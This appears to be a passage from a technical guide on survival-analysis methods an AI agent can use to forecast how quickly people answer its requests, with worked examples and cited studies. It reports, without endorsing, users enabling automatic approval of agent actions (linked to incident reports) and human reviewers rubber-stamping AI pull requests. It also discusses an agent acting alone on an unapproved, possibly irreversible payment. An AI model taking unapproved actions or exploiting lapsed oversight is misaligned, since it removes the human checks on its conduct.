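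Alberge and colleagues compared SurvICL with 20 other methods on 63 real data sets that they had not used to design it. The main measure was the integrated Brier score, an average squared error of the predicted probabilities over time. SurvICL beat the other method in 82.9% of its pairwise comparisons. The Cox model came second with 71.3%, ahead of every earlier foundation model and neural network, and SurvICL's lead over it was statistically significant.

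For an agent with a short log, the most important claim is that SurvICL is the first model to rank above Cox on small data sets. On the 70% of data sets with fewer than 1,000 cases, it won 84.9% of comparisons and Cox won 77.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, so although SurvICL ranked higher here, it might not on other data sets. Win rates also don't measure how large the improvements were. On data sets with more than 1,000 cases, an older model based on decision trees did best. Cox had a slightly better average rank than SurvICL when the researchers compared the average predicted curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve of the test data, though they note that Cox's method of estimating the baseline makes this almost automatic.

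None of the 63 data sets is described as a log of requests to people. SurvICL can't handle competing events, so withdrawals would have to count as censored, and it doesn't accept covariates that change during the wait. The agent could enter the time of sending, but SurvICL would then have to learn from examples that answers stop half an hour after a request sent at 16:30 and an hour and a half after one sent at 15:30. The discrete-time model needs only the clock time in each row. With a few hundred requests, an agent loses little by starting with either that model or a Cox model, fitted with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, as the benchmark's Cox model was.

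## When responders' habits change

So far the agent has treated its whole log as evidence of how people answer now. If the manager took over a second department in June, the requests from the spring make the manager look faster to answer than they are today. Statisticians call this kind of change over calendar time non-stationarity. The agent needs recent data to notice it, but those data are scarce, and they are biased towards short waits if the agent selects them carelessly.

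### Cycles, lasting changes and absences

A repeating pattern, such as slow Fridays or a busy last day of the month, doesn't make old data outdated. The agent can include the pattern as a covariate, as it does with the hour, once the log covers several repetitions. A four-month log, for example, contains four month-ends but may not include a summer holiday.

Some changes in a person's habits last, such as those that come from starting a new job, getting requests from more agents, or growing tired of answering them. Older requests then become a poor guide to whether the person will answer, and the agent should give them less weight. An absence, such as a sick day or a holiday, stops the answers for a while, but the old habits usually return afterward. The agent should keep its old records during an absence because they are its best guide to what will happen when the person is back.

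After one silent day, the agent often can't tell an absence from a lasting change, but the number of answers each day soon helps distinguish them. Suppose the manager usually gives about five answers a day but gave only six all last week. The manager has probably become slower if the six were spread over all five days, but has probably been away since Tuesday if all six came on Monday.

### Why recent answers look fast

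An agent that suspects a change will want to use only recent records, and answers are the easiest of these to collect. Suppose a colleague answers at a constant rate and takes 24 hours on average. If the agent looks only at answered requests from the last 24 hours, it sees 37% of the requests it sent in that time, with an average wait of 6.8 hours. A request sent three hours ago is included only if its answer took less than three hours. This is right truncation again, and here the agent causes it by how it selects its records.

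In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) estimated the delay between a patient's first symptoms and the official report of the case. The delay shortened sharply in the second half of 2020, so they used only patients whose symptoms had begun in the previous 90 days. They also had to deal with truncation, because the most recent of these patients were in the data only if their cases had been reported quickly.

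Jahja and colleagues' correction estimates how common long delays are from older cases only, and how common short delays are from all cases. Suppose 100 older requests were answered, 30 within five minutes, 30 between five and ten minutes, and 40 later. A newer batch, sent ten minutes ago, has 50 answers so far, 35 of them within five minutes. Only the older requests show what share of answers take more than ten minutes, and that share is 40%. Among all answers within ten minutes, 65 of 110 (59%) came within five. The corrected share within five minutes is therefore 59% of the remaining 60%, or 35%. Simple pooling would give 65 of 150, or 43%. In their tests, the correction brought estimates much closer to those from the complete data at every lag tested.

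An agent with a row for every request can instead treat pending requests as censored at the current time and use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. That removes the bias, but three hours after a change, the agent still has no data on how often requests sent since the change are answered after more than three hours.

The same gap can make a regression model detect a change that didn't happen. If the agent trains a model on whether requests got an answer within a day, a request from this morning can only be counted as a yes, because a no takes a full day to confirm. A model that can recognise new requests, perhaps from the version number of a message template, may then learn that new requests get answers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this administrative-cutoff leakage in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*.

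One simulation generated 10,000 records over eight years, with neither the date nor any other feature affecting the event. For events within five years, a yes-or-no classifier still got a ranking score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing, and a discrete-time survival model got 0.73. Reweighting the survival model's data for censoring lowered its score only to 0.70, because no recent records had five event-free years and could be given more weight. The score fell to 0.50 when every record had at least five years of possible follow-up. In a control version where the risk did rise over the years, the score stayed above 0.5 after the same correction.

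Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in 25,511 mammograms. When outcomes were recorded only up to the date of the last images, their model scored 0.86 at predicting cancer within five years. After five more years of follow-up, a model trained in the same way scored 0.68. An agent checking whether fewer people now answer within a day should therefore compare only requests that it sent at least a day ago and watched for a full day.

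### Dating the waiting minutes instead of the requests

Period analysis addresses the shortage of recent long waits by assigning a date to each minute of waiting instead of to each request. Brenner and Gefeller (1997) set out the method in *Deriving more up-to-date estimates of long-term patient survival*, a year after their first paper on it for cancer registries. The agent chooses a recent calendar window and keeps only the minutes and answers that fall inside it, regardless of when it sent the request. It groups them by how long the request had been pending, divides answers by minutes in each group, and builds the survival curve from those rates.

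In the following invented example it is 16:00 and the window began at 14:00.

| Request | Sent | Ended | Part of the wait inside the window | Minutes in 0–30 | Minutes in 30–60 | Minutes in 60–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:20 | Answered 13:30 | None | | | |
| B | 13:20 | Answered 14:10 | 40–50 | | 10, answer | |
| C | 12:40 | Timed out 14:40 | 80–120 | | | 40 |
| D | 13:45 | Answered 15:15 | 15–90 | 15 | 30 | 30, answer |
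| E | 14:20 | Answered 14:40 | 0–20 | 20, answer | | |
| F | 15:10 | Still pending | 0–50 | 30 | 20 | |
| G | 15:50 | Still pending | 0–10 | 10 | | |
| Total | | | | 75, 1 answer | 60, 1 answer | 70, 1 answer |

The answer rate is 1/75 per minute for the first 30 minutes, 1/60 from minute 30 to minute 60, and 1/70 from minute 60 to minute 120. The estimated share of requests still unanswered is e^(−30/75) = 67% at minute 30, 41% at minute 60 and 17% at minute 120. A request still unanswered after 30 minutes has a 1 − e^(−30/60) = 39% chance of an answer in the next 30 minutes.

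The agent sent only E, F and G inside the window, and they give no information about waits longer than 50 minutes, so the later part of the curve comes from B, C and D. B doesn't count for its first 40 minutes, just like a request that the agent takes over partway through the wait. The agent can also use the Kaplan–Meier formula here, with each older request joining the risk set late. The early risk sets may then be very small, and if every request in one of them gets an answer at the same moment, the curve drops to zero and stays there.

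Three answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a real window would cover days or weeks. The method matters most when waits are long compared with the window. If every request ends within an hour and the window is a month, hardly any requests start before the window and end inside it.

*The period analysis methodology in survival analysis* (Brenner, 2004) describes two ways to estimate 20-year survival from a cancer registry with data from 1980 to 2000. The traditional estimate follows patients diagnosed in 1980. The period estimate for 2000 multiplies first-year survival among patients diagnosed in 1999 and 2000 by second-year survival among those diagnosed in 1998 and 1999, and so on. The two methods agree when survival isn't changing, but can differ widely when it is. In Germany, estimated 15-year survival for children with acute non-lymphocytic leukaemia was 36% by the traditional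 method and 57% by the period method.

Brenner compares the period curve to life expectancy, which combines this year's death rates at every age into one lifetime, although no newborn will live through exactly those rates. The curve likewise describes a hypothetical request that is subject to the window's answer rates at every stage of its wait.

When survival improves very fast, even the period estimate lags. Brenner and Spix (2003), in *Combining cohort and period methods for retrospective time trend analyses*, found such a lag for American breast cancer patients in the 1980s. An agent should expect a lag if a change affects only requests sent after it. If the agent starts writing clearer messages today, its older pending requests are still unclear, and the minutes they add to the window reflect the old style. But a manager who becomes busier answers old and new requests more slowly from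 the same day, so the slowdown appears in the window at every stage of the wait.

### Updating the level and keeping the ratios

A short window gives the agent few answers from which to estimate the effects of urgency, hour and responder. In *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020) estimate such effects from the full data, then re-estimate only the baseline rate from the window. An agent could learn from a year of requests that urgency doubles the answer rate, then use the last month to estimate the current rate for non-urgent requests.

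The test used data on 48,861 people with colon cancer diagnosed between 1996 and 2005. Using only a window covering the last two years cut the number of deaths from 12,040 to 2,900 and roughly doubled the standard errors of the effects. For patients diagnosed in 2006, the model without an update predicted 17% more cancer deaths within ten years than occurred. Updating the baseline reduced the excess to 9%, and a model built entirely from the window did about as well. An older model, based on patients from 1986 to 1995, underestimated ten-year survival by 12 percentage points, and updating its baseline reduced the error to less than two points.

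The method assumes that the effects haven't changed. If the manager's new job moves their working day from mornings to evenings, updating the baseline won't help, because the estimated effect of the hour is now wrong. As an informal check, Booth and colleagues suggest comparing the effects estimated from the full data with those estimated from the window. For logs with withdrawals, *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* (Booth, Mozumder and colleagues, 2023) shows how to update the baseline separately for each kind of ending. An agent needs this if its own rate of withdrawals has changed.

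### Letting old evidence fade

A window gives full weight to a minute 29 days ago and none to a minute 31 days ago. Exponential discounting lets the weight decline gradually instead. For each stretch of the wait, the agent keeps a running number of answers, D, and of waiting minutes, E. Every evening it multiplies both by a factor γ slightly below 1 and adds the day's new answers d and minutes e:

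D ← γD + d, E ← γE + e

The estimated answer rate is D/E. With γ = 0.906, a day's evidence loses half its weight in a week. As in period analysis, the agent has to count each minute of waiting on the day it passed. If it added a request's whole wait on the day of the answer, a period of silence wouldn't affect the estimate until it was over.

A short half-life makes the estimate adapt quickly but leaves it noisy. Suppose the manager's answer rate is 0.05 per minute and the agent waits a total of 480 minutes a week, getting about 24 answers. Then the answer rate drops by three quarters, to 0.0125 per minute, while the weekly waiting time, for simplicity, stays the same.

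| Half-life | Typical error of the rate while nothing changes | Forecast one week after the drop: answer within 20 minutes (true chance 22%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 22% | 27% |
| 1 week | 12% | 46% |
| 4 weeks | 6% | 59% |
| 12 weeks | 3% | 62% |

The 12-week version has hardly moved from the old forecast of 63%. But for a colleague who gives a tenth as many answers, the errors in the middle column are about three times as large, and a half-life of two days would be useless. The agent can use a longer half-life for people it seldom asks, or add the fading counts to a prior, which gives (a + D)/(b + E). With the prior included, the estimate drifts back to it if the agent asks nobody for a while. A person's own long-run record usually makes a better prior than the group average.

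Survival methods that update continuously don't necessarily adapt to change. *Online survival analysis with quantile regression* (2025) saves storage by processing censored data in batches and discarding the old ones, but it assumes that every batch follows the same model, so it doesn't help when habits change. *Online Survival Analysis* (2026) updates a Cox model while some outcomes are still pending, so that a system can adjust its choices without waiting for them. An agent would still have to decide how quickly to reduce the weight of old results.

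### An alarm for sudden change

Discounting forgets at the same speed whether or not anything has happened. An alarm can tell the agent when to forget faster. At the manager's old rate of 0.05 per minute, 480 waiting minutes in the last week should have brought 0.05 × 480 = 24 answers. Only six came. If answers are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or fewer is

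e^(−24) × (1 + 24 + 24²/2! + … + 24⁶/6!) = 0.000013

or about 1 in 76,000.

The agent has to take the circumstances into account when it calculates the expected number of answers. If 360 of the 480 minutes fell at night, when the rate is 0.0005 per minute, it should have expected 120 × 0.05 + 360 × 0.0005 = 6.2 answers, so six is an ordinary result.

Frequent checking also produces false alarms. An agent that tests ten colleagues every week makes 520 tests a year, so a threshold of 1 in 100 would give about five false alarms. One remedy is a running likelihood ratio, which compares the old rate with, say, half of it. Every waiting minute multiplies the ratio by e^0.025 and every answer halves it. After the bad week the ratio is e^12/2⁶, or about 2,500. If the old rate still holds and the agent started the ratio at 1 on a date fixed in advance, the chance that it ever gets that high is at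 most 1 in 2,500, however often the agent checks. Statisticians call such guarantees anytime-valid, and *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (2026) covers their use for rates and survival curves that depend on covariates.

After a year of normal answers, though, the ratio is so small that it takes a long time to recover. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by tracking the logarithm of the ratio and resetting it to zero whenever it would fall below. The score rises by 0.025 with every waiting minute and falls by 0.69 with every answer. The bad week adds 7.8, which is enough by itself to set off an alarm with a threshold of 7. If the rate had only halved, the score would rise by about 3.7 a week and reach the threshold after roughly two weeks. The last time the score was at zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, so the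 agent can start its new window there.

The CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the agent can set the threshold by simulating answers at the old rate. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) cites versions of the chart for survival data, including one based on the Cox model.

### When one absence silences every request

The figure of 1 in 76,000 relies on answers being independent, and answers from the same person often aren't. If eight requests are pending with the manager during a one-hour meeting, they add up to 480 waiting minutes but are evidence of only one hour of silence.

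Suppose the manager is away on one in five working days, chosen at random, and answers nothing on those days. On the other days the rate is 0.0625, so the long-run average is still 0.05. If the agent waits a total of 96 minutes every working day, the expected number of answers in a week is still 24. But the chance of six or fewer rises to about 1 in 150, because the manager is sometimes away for three or four days in one week. Such a week should occur about once every three years even if the manager's habits don't change. It will occur more often if absences are clustered, as in a holiday.

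The agent should therefore group its requests by day, or by absence where it can identify one. To judge a bad week, it can repeatedly draw five past days at random and see how often the answers fall as far below expectation as they did that week. Drawing whole weeks is better if absences often last several days. Greenwood's formula for the uncertainty of the survival curve treats requests as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when a few absences cause most of the unanswered requests. Resampling whole days widens the intervals appropriately.

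Shared silence is also useful for forecasting, because the agent can learn about one request from the others. Suppose the manager is away on one day in twenty, and this morning three requests have each been pending for 20 minutes. At 0.05 per minute, a manager who was present would have given three answers on average by now, and the chance of none is e^(−3) = 5%. The chance that the manager is away has risen from 5% to

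0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 51%

Three unanswered requests are weaker evidence that a manager is away if the manager saves up requests and answers them together. An answer to any of the three would immediately show that the manager is there. If several people stop answering at the same time, the agent should suspect a public holiday or a broken channel before it lowers its estimate for each of them.

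### When the agent's own requests slow people down

Each request also leaves the responder less time for the others. Suppose a person handles requests one at a time in order of arrival and spends an average of ten minutes on each. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, the answer rate for a new request equals the handling rate minus the arrival rate, a standard result from queueing theory.

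| Requests arriving per hour | Answer rate per minute | Average wait (minutes) | Chance of an answer within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 20 | 63% |
| 4.8 | 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 | 50 | 33% |
| 5.4 | 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 | 100 | 18% |

When requests rise from three an hour to 5.4, the average wait becomes five times as long, even though the person works as fast as before. An agent that learned its answer rate at three requests an hour would then be badly wrong. If ten agents share the person, each may have sent only a few of the requests, so it will see the slowdown but not the increase in requests that caused it.

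The number of pending requests and the number sent recently can both serve as covariates. As with the urgent label, though, they may predict delays without causing them, for instance if busy days also bring more meetings. To measure how the number of requests it sends affects delays, the agent could choose some days at random and, on those days, hold back requests that can wait.

The recent evidence comes mostly from code review, where AI agents have greatly increased the number of changes awaiting human review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of surveyed reviewers reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company in which AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only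 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approvals without comment roughly doubled. Substantive reviews became slower and did not return to their earlier speed.

Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for human review on many of them. If a log recorded only the time to approval, a reader could easily conclude that people had become faster.

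*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they wrote 22% fewer inline comments, and the wait for a review grew about 3.5-fold. The size of the pull requests hadn't changed, and approval of human-written ones fell over the same period. The paper attributes the shift to the reviewers' experience rather than the calendar date. If that also holds for help requests, the agent should include the number of earlier requests to a person as a covariate, since a new colleague may at first answer as quickly as the others once did. The study didn't randomly assign some reviewers a lighter load, so it can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of a growing queue.

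The number of requests a contributor sends may matter more than whether an AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the share of pull requests in open-source AI projects that got a review from someone other than the author. The share stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was lower for AI-written ones, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. For the contributors who submitted the most, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some of them may have merged their changes without asking for a review, so a missing review isn't necessarily an ignored request.

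Fatigue can also make answers faster. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than from preference. Some people stop answering individual requests and turn on automatic approval, which played a part in 80 of the 290 AI agent incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Users turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports don't show how common the setting is, but usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of Claude Code turn it on more often than new users and interrupt the agent more often.

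In a log, automatic approval looks like the user suddenly answering every request within a second. The agent should record these approvals as coming from a setting and leave them out of the user's answer rate. Otherwise, after the user turns the setting off, the agent will predict instant answers even when the user is away.

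## Checking the forecast before relying on it

A model can fit the log it was built from and still be wrong about next week's requests. The agent therefore has to test the model on requests that were not used to build it, comparing the forecasts with what happened, even though many of those requests will have timed out too.

### Forecasting later requests from earlier ones

The agent should fit the model to older requests, such as those from January to August, and test it on newer ones, such as those from September. If the agent split the log at random, some September requests would be used to fit the model, so its forecasts for that month could already reflect a slowdown in September. The agent should also settle choices such as the half-life of old evidence before it looks at the September data.

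Each test forecast may use only what the agent knew at that moment. Suppose the agent sent a request at 16:00 on 31 August and someone answered it at 11:00 the next morning. If the agent replays a forecast as of 9:00 that morning, the request has to enter the training data as 17 hours of silence, although the log now contains the answer. The agent also has to calculate a colleague's past answer rate only from what it knew by 9:00. It can use what it learned later only to determine the outcomes of the test requests.

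The agent should test forecasts made during the wait as well as at sending. In the earlier example, where half of requests reach someone at their desk and half reach someone away, the chance of an answer within twenty minutes of sending is 58%. A constant-rate model tuned to that figure would pass a test at sending. But after ten minutes of silence, it would still forecast a 58% chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes, when the true chance is 29%. To catch this error, the agent can take all test requests still pending and under observation at minute 10, forecast each one again, and repeat the test at minute 30.

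*Dynamic multimodal survival prediction in multiple myeloma* includes a test of this kind on patients still under observation after twelve months. Predicted and observed survival differed by an average of 11.8 percentage points over the following year and 8.8 over the following two years. The paper calls this broadly consistent, but an error of twelve points could easily change an agent's decision to wait.

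### Calibration at a fixed horizon

A forecast is calibrated if about 30% of the requests with a 30% forecast get an answer within the horizon, and likewise for every other percentage. The quickest check is to compare averages. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* subtracts the Kaplan–Meier estimate from the mean predicted survival at five and ten years, and uses Greenwood's formula to calculate the confidence interval. An agent can do the same for the chance of an answer within twenty minutes.

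Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the agent should also group the test requests by forecast chance and compare each group's mean forecast with that group's Kaplan–Meier estimate. In the following invented test, the agent forecast the chance that each of 300 pending requests would be answered within twenty minutes. Some of the requests timed out after ten minutes.

| Mean forecast | Requests | Answers in first 10 minutes | Timeouts at minute 10 | Answers in next 10 minutes | Raw share answered | Kaplan–Meier estimate (95% interval) |
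|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 10 | 30 | 6 of 60 | 16% | 19% (10–28%) |
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 of 50 | 35% | 44% (32–56%) |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 58% (47–69%) |

The estimate for the last group is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. The average forecast, 42%, is close to the 40% average of the three estimates, but the model's highest forecasts are probably too high. The evidence is not strong, since the 70% forecast is only just outside the interval and the agent has checked three groups. The raw shares count timeouts as failures, so they misleadingly make the lowest group look almost perfectly calibrated and the highest look twenty points off instead of twelve.

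*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* describes grouping as apparently the most common approach, but notes that the boundaries are arbitrary and that grouping can lose precision. Booth and colleagues avoid groups by giving each case a pseudo-value:

n × (estimate from all n cases) − (n − 1) × (estimate without this case)

In the log of twelve requests, the estimated chance of an answer within thirty minutes is 60%. Leaving out the request answered at minute 2 lowers the estimate to 56.4%, so that request's pseudo-value is 12 × 0.6 − 11 × 0.564 ≈ 1. A request that timed out at minute 10 has a pseudo-value of 0.4, which is the estimated chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30. Some pseudo-values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they mean little individually. The agent plots them against the forecasts and draws a smooth curve through them, which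 should lie close to the diagonal.

If people or the agent can end requests in other ways, the observed figure must match the question the forecast answers. *The C-index illusion* (Da Silva and Alvares, 2026) compares two estimates for loans between private individuals, where early repayment rules out a default. The estimated chance of default within a year was 22.2% when repayments were censored and 20.0% with the Aalen–Johansen estimate. In the riskiest group, the gap was 3.9 percentage points. An agent that forecasts the share of requests people will answer, given its usual withdrawals, should therefore check its forecast against the Aalen–Johansen estimate in each group.

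None of these checks can detect an informative timeout that affects the test data the same way as the training data. In the earlier log of urgent and routine requests, the pooled curve gave an 18% chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 instead of the true 38%. A pooled Kaplan–Meier estimate from next month's requests would also be 18%, so the forecast would look calibrated. To detect the error, the agent needs test requests whose outcomes it can see regardless of its usual timeouts, such as requests it randomly chose to keep open.

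### The Brier score with censoring weights

The Brier score measures the forecast's error at one horizon. It is the average squared difference between the forecast chance of an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer came in time and 0 if not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecast of 50% for every request scores 0.25.

A request that timed out before the horizon has no outcome to compare. Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, developed measures of prediction error that random censoring does not bias in large samples. Their version of the Brier score gives more weight to the requests whose outcome the agent saw:

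BS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (oᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast, oᵢ is the outcome and wᵢ is the inverse of the chance that the agent would have watched long enough to see that outcome. If Q(u) is the chance that a timeout is longer than u minutes, the weights are:

- 1/Q(y), with Q taken just before y, for a request answered at minute y, within the horizon
- 1/Q(horizon) for a request still unanswered and under observation after the horizon
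- 0 for a request that timed out before the horizon

The agent estimates Q with the Kaplan–Meier formula, swapping the roles of answers and timeouts. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains that the weights grow with time because censoring is more likely to hide the outcome of a case that lasts longer.

Six invented requests with a thirty-minute horizon show the calculation.

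| Request | Forecast | What happened | Weight | Squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Answered at minute 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 70% | Answered at minute 8 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 50% | Timed out at minute 10 | 0 | | 0 |
| D | 40% | Timed out at minute 10 | 0 | | 0 |
| E | 50% | Answered at minute 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| F | 30% | Unanswered at minute 30 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

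The agent gave up on two of the four requests pending at minute 10, so Q falls to one half and E and F count double. The score is 0.81/6 = 0.135.

The score of 0.135 means little without a comparison. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that the expected score has two parts, the average squared difference between the forecast and true chances and the average of c(1 − c), where c is the true chance. Even a perfect forecast of a 40% chance therefore scores 0.24 on average. The natural benchmark is a pooled curve from earlier data. If that curve gave all six requests a 60% chance, it would score 0.227. The skill score would then be 1 − 0.135/0.227 = 0.40, so the model's score would be 40% lower than the benchmark's.

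The benchmark also helps compare forecasts over different horizons. Da Silva and Alvares tested a model of when users stop taking part in an online community, and its Brier score rose from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months. The pooled curve's score also rose, from 0.189 to 0.226. The model's skill was 0.135 at 12 months and 0.145 at 36, so its higher Brier score does not show that it got worse relative to the benchmark.

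The weights can fail if the agent's timeouts follow a rule. Suppose urgent requests time out if they are still unanswered after ten minutes, and the horizon is thirty minutes. If the agent estimates Q separately for urgent requests, Q is 1 until minute 10 and 0 afterwards. Urgent requests answered within ten minutes then get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, so a model would score best by forecasting a 100% chance of an answer for every urgent request.

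Kvamme and Borgan propose the administrative Brier score for this situation. It drops the weights and scores only the requests whose planned timeout reached the horizon, including those answered early. They tested it on customers leaving KKBox, a music streaming service. At long horizons, a classifier that had discarded censored customers scored better than a survival model with the usual weights, but worse with the administrative score. The true chances for these customers are unknown, but in a simulation where they were known, a biased classifier got a better weighted score than the true probabilities.

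Like Kaplan and Meier's reduced-sample estimate, this score requires the planned timeout of every request, and the agent must not have changed that timeout in response to events during the wait. The score covers only requests with long timeouts, so it doesn't test the forecast for urgent requests after minute 10.

The check can be more misleading when timeouts are related to response times in a way the recorded facts don't explain. In a simulation, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025, *Position*) kept the type of model fixed and made censoring depend more and more on the event times. The model's true average Brier score worsened from 0.090 under random censoring to 0.245 under the strongest dependence. The scores calculated from censored data became increasingly biased, and could even improve while the true score worsened.

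### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable pairs of requests that a model puts in the right order. Singh and colleagues used it for their email models. Two requests are comparable if one got its answer while the agent was still waiting for the other, and their order is right if the request answered first had the higher forecast.

The six requests above form fifteen pairs, of which ten are comparable. Request A got its answer before the other five, B before the remaining four, and E before F. C and E aren't comparable because C timed out before E's answer came. The forecasts are in the right order in all ten pairs, so the index is 1.

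If the agent halves every forecast, the order stays the same and the index is still 1, but A's chance falls from 80% to 40% and the Brier score rises from 0.135 to 0.325. A pooled curve gives every request the same forecast when it is sent, so it can't rank them, but its probabilities may be right on average.

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not suit their stated aim or relied on censoring assumptions without justifying or correcting for them. Da Silva and Alvares checked published models for the consequences. They reproduced a model of hard-drive failure with an index of 0.96. It predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within 12 months and 12.4% within 36, but 4.3% and 14.6% did. They compared these figures on the same data they had used to fit the model, so a change in conditions can't explain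 the gap. They had planned to test the model on new data, but could not fit it on the training part alone.

In the loan data, the model with the slightly better index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse Brier score (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models to compare, the reversal could be due to chance. Both Brier scores are poor, since a constant forecast of 50% would normally score about 0.25.

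The concordance index is also hard to compare between studies, because definitions and software differ in which pairs they compare and how they treat ties and censoring (*The C-index Multiverse*, 2025). A low index doesn't prove that a model is useless, as the index can severely understate a model's value for clinical decisions (*Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, 2026). An agent can use a ranking to choose which of three colleagues to ask, but it needs the probability itself to decide whether to wait another twenty minutes.

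### Counting answers and separate occasions

The precision of an estimated answer rate depends on the number of answers, not the number of requests. For d answers in E waiting minutes, the log-likelihood of a rate λ is d ln λ − λE. Its second derivative is −d/λ², so the standard error of the estimated rate is about λ/√d, or 1/√d as a share of the rate.

The table assumes an estimated rate of 0.02 per minute, which gives a 33% chance of an answer within twenty minutes.

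| Answers in the log | Relative standard error of the rate | 95% interval for the twenty-minute chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 14% to 66% |
| 16 | 25% | 22% to 48% |
| 100 | 10% | 28% to 38% |
| 400 | 5% | 30% to 36% |

The relative precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of answers, so 16 answers from 1,000 requests give no better relative precision than 16 answers from 20. The timed-out requests still matter because the time spent waiting on them lowers the estimated rate. With no answers, relative precision can't be calculated this way, but the agent can still find an upper limit on the rate. If the rate were above 3/E, where E is the total minutes waited, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no answers. After 1,000 minutes of waiting without an answer, that limit is 0.3% per minute, or a 6% chance of an answer within twenty minutes.

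Shared absences reduce the precision further. If the agent sends m requests a day and the outcomes within a day have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight requests a day and a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes on the same day, the design effect is 3.1, so 800 requests give about as much information as 258 independent ones.

For a realistic interval, the agent can resample whole days, or longer blocks if absences last longer:

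1. Draw as many days from the log as it contains, allowing the same day to come up more than once.
2. Take all the requests sent on each drawn day, refit the model and calculate the forecast.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the forecasts.

This method can't give a reliable interval from a log with only a few days or absences, however many requests the log contains. To compare two models, the agent should score both on the same resampled days, so that an unusually silent day affects both. Da Silva and Alvares used such a paired comparison, resampling users instead of days, to check whether their model's skill differed between 12 and 36 months. The difference was 0.010, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.028, so the data don't show a change in either direction.

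### When to prefer a pooled curve

A covariate model is more flexible than a pooled curve, but it has to estimate more from the same answers. Suppose two colleagues have true chances of 30% and 40% of answering within twenty minutes, and the agent has watched n requests to each for the full time. If it pools them, it forecasts about 35% for both and is wrong by five points each time. If it separates them, each estimate has about twice the variance. The average squared errors are

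Pooled: 0.05² + 0.1125/n
Separate: 0.225/n

Separate estimates are more accurate than a pooled one only after more than 45 requests to each colleague. If the true chances were 20% and 50%, five requests to each would be enough. The agent should therefore start with the circumstances that make the largest difference, such as whether it is working hours or night, and either leave small differences between colleagues for later or use partial pooling.

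The agent should use the pooled curve if, on the later test requests, the covariate model's Brier score isn't clearly better or its forecasts are badly calibrated in the range that affects decisions. The pooled curve is also easier to check and to update when the human's habits change.

If timeouts depend on urgency, a curve pooled across all requests is biased, and the agent needs separate curves for urgent and routine requests even if it has little data. A pooled curve is also right only for the usual mix of requests, so an agent that starts working nights can't rely on one from office hours.

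### What the decision needs

Choosing between waiting and acting requires more than one percentage. A usable forecast for a payment request that has been pending for ten minutes might contain these invented values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance of an answer in the next 10 minutes | 25% (interval 18–34%) |
| In the next 20 minutes | 40% (31–51%) |
| In the next 50 minutes | 55% (44–67%) |
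| Longest wait supported by data | 60 minutes after sending |
| Last check | 1 October 2026, on requests sent in September |

Forecasting at several horizons lets the agent compare a short extension with a long one. The longest supported wait should be the last minute at which the risk set still contains a reasonable number of requests, such as twenty, rather than the longest timeout in the log, which only one request may have reached. If the longest supported wait is fifty minutes and the decision concerns the next three hours, the fifty-minute forecast can still provide a lower limit, because the chance of an answer can't fall as the wait gets longer.

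A forecast that is too high has different consequences from one that is too low. Suppose waiting twenty minutes is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 30%. If the agent forecasts 40% when the true chance is 20%, it waits, and four times in five no answer comes. If it forecasts 20% when the true chance is 40%, it acts alone, even though waiting would have brought an answer two times in five. When a payment is due tomorrow, a needless wait may do little harm, but an unapproved payment may be impossible to reverse.

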